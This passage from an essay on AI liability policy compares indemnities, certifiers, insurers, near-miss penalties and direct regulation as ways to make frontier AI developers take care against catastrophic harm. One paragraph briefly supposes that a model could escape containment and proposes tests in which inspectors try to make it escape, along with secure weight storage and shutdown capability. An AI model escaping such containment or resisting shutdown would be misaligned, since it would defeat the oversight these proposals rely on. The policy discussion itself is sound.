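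Ball anticipated this problem and proposed that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, in which case every developer it had certified would lose its protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a certifier known for leniency. But the commission would need the expertise to recognise a bad audit, and Weil points out that a government with that expertise would have less need for private certifiers. The commission might also hesitate to impose such a severe penalty if the certifier served several leading developers, some of which had done nothing wrong.

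Weaker protection would preserve more of the incentive to exceed the standard. Ball suggests limiting the full shield to harm below a threshold such as $500 million. For greater harm, a court might presume that a certified developer had been careful but let victims prove otherwise. Connecticut has begun to test a weaker version. According to Weil, a law enacted in 2026 allows up to five certifiers, whose approval helps a company in court but does not fully protect it.

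Weil would rather have insurers certify developers, since insurers lose money when they pass a dangerous one. Underwriters Laboratories, whose mark appears on many electrical goods, began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers who needed to know which equipment was safe. Weil accepts that insurers would be no better than paid auditors at judging catastrophes too large for insurers to cover.

### Simpler rules

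Some rules could protect against moral hazard without anyone having to price each developer's risk. Governments could attach them to any help they give.

The government could leave the developer with part of any loss. An indemnity that starts at $10 billion already does this, but it gives the developer no financial reason to stop a $20 billion accident from becoming a $100 billion disaster. If the developer also had to pay 20 percent of everything above $10 billion, the larger disaster would cost it another $16 billion. With a total of $28 billion at stake, it would spend $121 million on care instead of $69 million. The government would have to stop the developer from buying private insurance for its share, or at least make sure the insurer charged careless developers more. It would also have to prevent the owners from moving money out of the company before an accident.

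A government could refuse to protect developers that had been grossly negligent. Suppose courts would treat spending below $100 million as gross negligence. A developer with the $10 billion indemnity would then increase its spending from $69 million to $100 million, but no further. The rule sets a minimum for everyone and does not reward care above it. Victims should still be paid, so the government could compensate them and then recover the money from the developer.

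Penalties that no indemnity covers, like those the Energy Department imposed on its nuclear contractors, would also suit arrangements in which the government provides security. A developer that failed a mock attack at the level it was supposed to withstand could have to pay a fine even if nobody had stolen anything.

Weil would have courts impose extra damages after near misses. Suppose one in a hundred near misses of a certain kind would turn into a $1 trillion catastrophe. A developer worth $100 billion could not pay for the catastrophe, but it could pay $10 billion for each near miss, which would average $1 trillion per catastrophe. Trout objected in 2024 that such damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, that juries' estimates would vary wildly, and that developers might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in good engineers. A fixed schedule of fines would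 be more predictable. As with other incidents, the penalty for concealing a near miss would have to be larger than the fine for the near miss itself.

A statute could establish that passing a government test is no defence in court. It could bind a jury, which the British institute's own disclaimer does not. In the care model, risk doubles when official approval halves the damages a court would award, and this rule would prevent that increase.

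Such a rule would remove one of the reasons to volunteer for testing. Developers would still benefit from learning about faults before customers did, but some might decide the benefit was not worth delaying a launch. The rule would therefore work better with compulsory tests, or with a different reward for taking part.

### How the arrangements compare

The arrangements differ in how much someone must know about a developer before an accident, and in whether they still have an effect when the harm exceeds what any company could pay for.

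| Arrangement | Kind of state help it suits | What someone has to know | Effect when harm exceeds any company's assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity with a risk-based fee | Payment | Each developer's chance of causing a disaster | Still encourages care, because developers pay in advance |
| Insurer owned by developers | Payment, as a private alternative | Which precautions each member takes | Payout stops at the policy limit |
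| Shared residual liability | Payment, as a private alternative | Who caused the harm and how risky each competitor is | Competitors pay until they run out of money too |
| Certification with a safe harbour | Testing | Whether the developer meets the standard | Standard still applies, but adds no reason to exceed it |
| Retained share of the loss | Payment | The size of the loss | No further effect once the developer is bankrupt |
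| No protection for gross negligence | Payment or testing | How careful the developer was, after the event | No further effect once the developer is bankrupt |
| Penalties for lapses and near misses | Payment, security or testing | What went wrong and how serious it could have been | Still encourage care if the developer can afford each penalty |
| Passing a test is no defence | Testing | Nothing more than a court already needs to know | No further effect once the developer is bankrupt |

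The simpler rules need less information because, under most of them, a court or an inspector judges something that has already happened. Only arrangements that apply before a disaster keep their full effect on a developer that could not pay for the damage.

### When nobody is left to pay or sue

Liability cannot deter developers from risking a catastrophe that would leave no court or plaintiff behind. Shifting liability to competitors, insurers or taxpayers would not help, because they would be gone too. Trout acknowledges that a government is also judgment-proof against an existential risk.

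A fee paid in advance would avoid this problem, although it would be a tax on risk, since the government could not keep its side of the bargain. The amount would be hard to set. If officials valued the loss at $100 trillion and experts thought that a training run had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it, the fee would be $10 million. At 1 in 1,000, it would be $100 billion. Experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause an extinction-level event at 5 percent, while a tenth of them put it at 25 percent or more. Penalties for near misses reduce this guesswork, but a catastrophe might happen without a near miss first.

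Direct regulation can require a precaution or stop a project before anyone is harmed. A regulator might forbid a developer to connect a new model to the internet until inspectors had tried and failed to make it escape. To enforce the rule, the regulator could close the test site or refuse permission to release the model, either of which would immediately cost the developer money. The regulator would have to judge whether the containment worked, which is difficult, but it would not have to calculate the probability of human extinction to set a price.

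Chen's economic model of AI-powered products supports the same conclusion. In the model, well-designed liability can produce the right amount of care for ordinary risks, but not when research is aimed at reducing an extreme risk. Rules that limit the extreme risk directly can do better. Weil likewise wants insurers to handle losses that private money can cover and public officials to oversee the rest. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments to those officials and would be liable for false ones.

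Ball and Friedman doubt that regulators can keep up with AI, because developers know more and move faster. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules for every model, but a weaker argument against a few lasting requirements, such as secure storage of model weights, tested containment and the ability to shut a system down. Private insurers or certifiers could work out the details, as long as the government kept enough expertise to check their work. Trout warns that successful private regulation might discourage governments from building that expertise.

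Regulation has the same weakness as certification, since a developer that satisfies the rules has no legal reason to look for dangers the rules don't cover. An extinction-level disaster would kill its managers too, which should be reason enough to keep looking, but only if they believe the danger is real.
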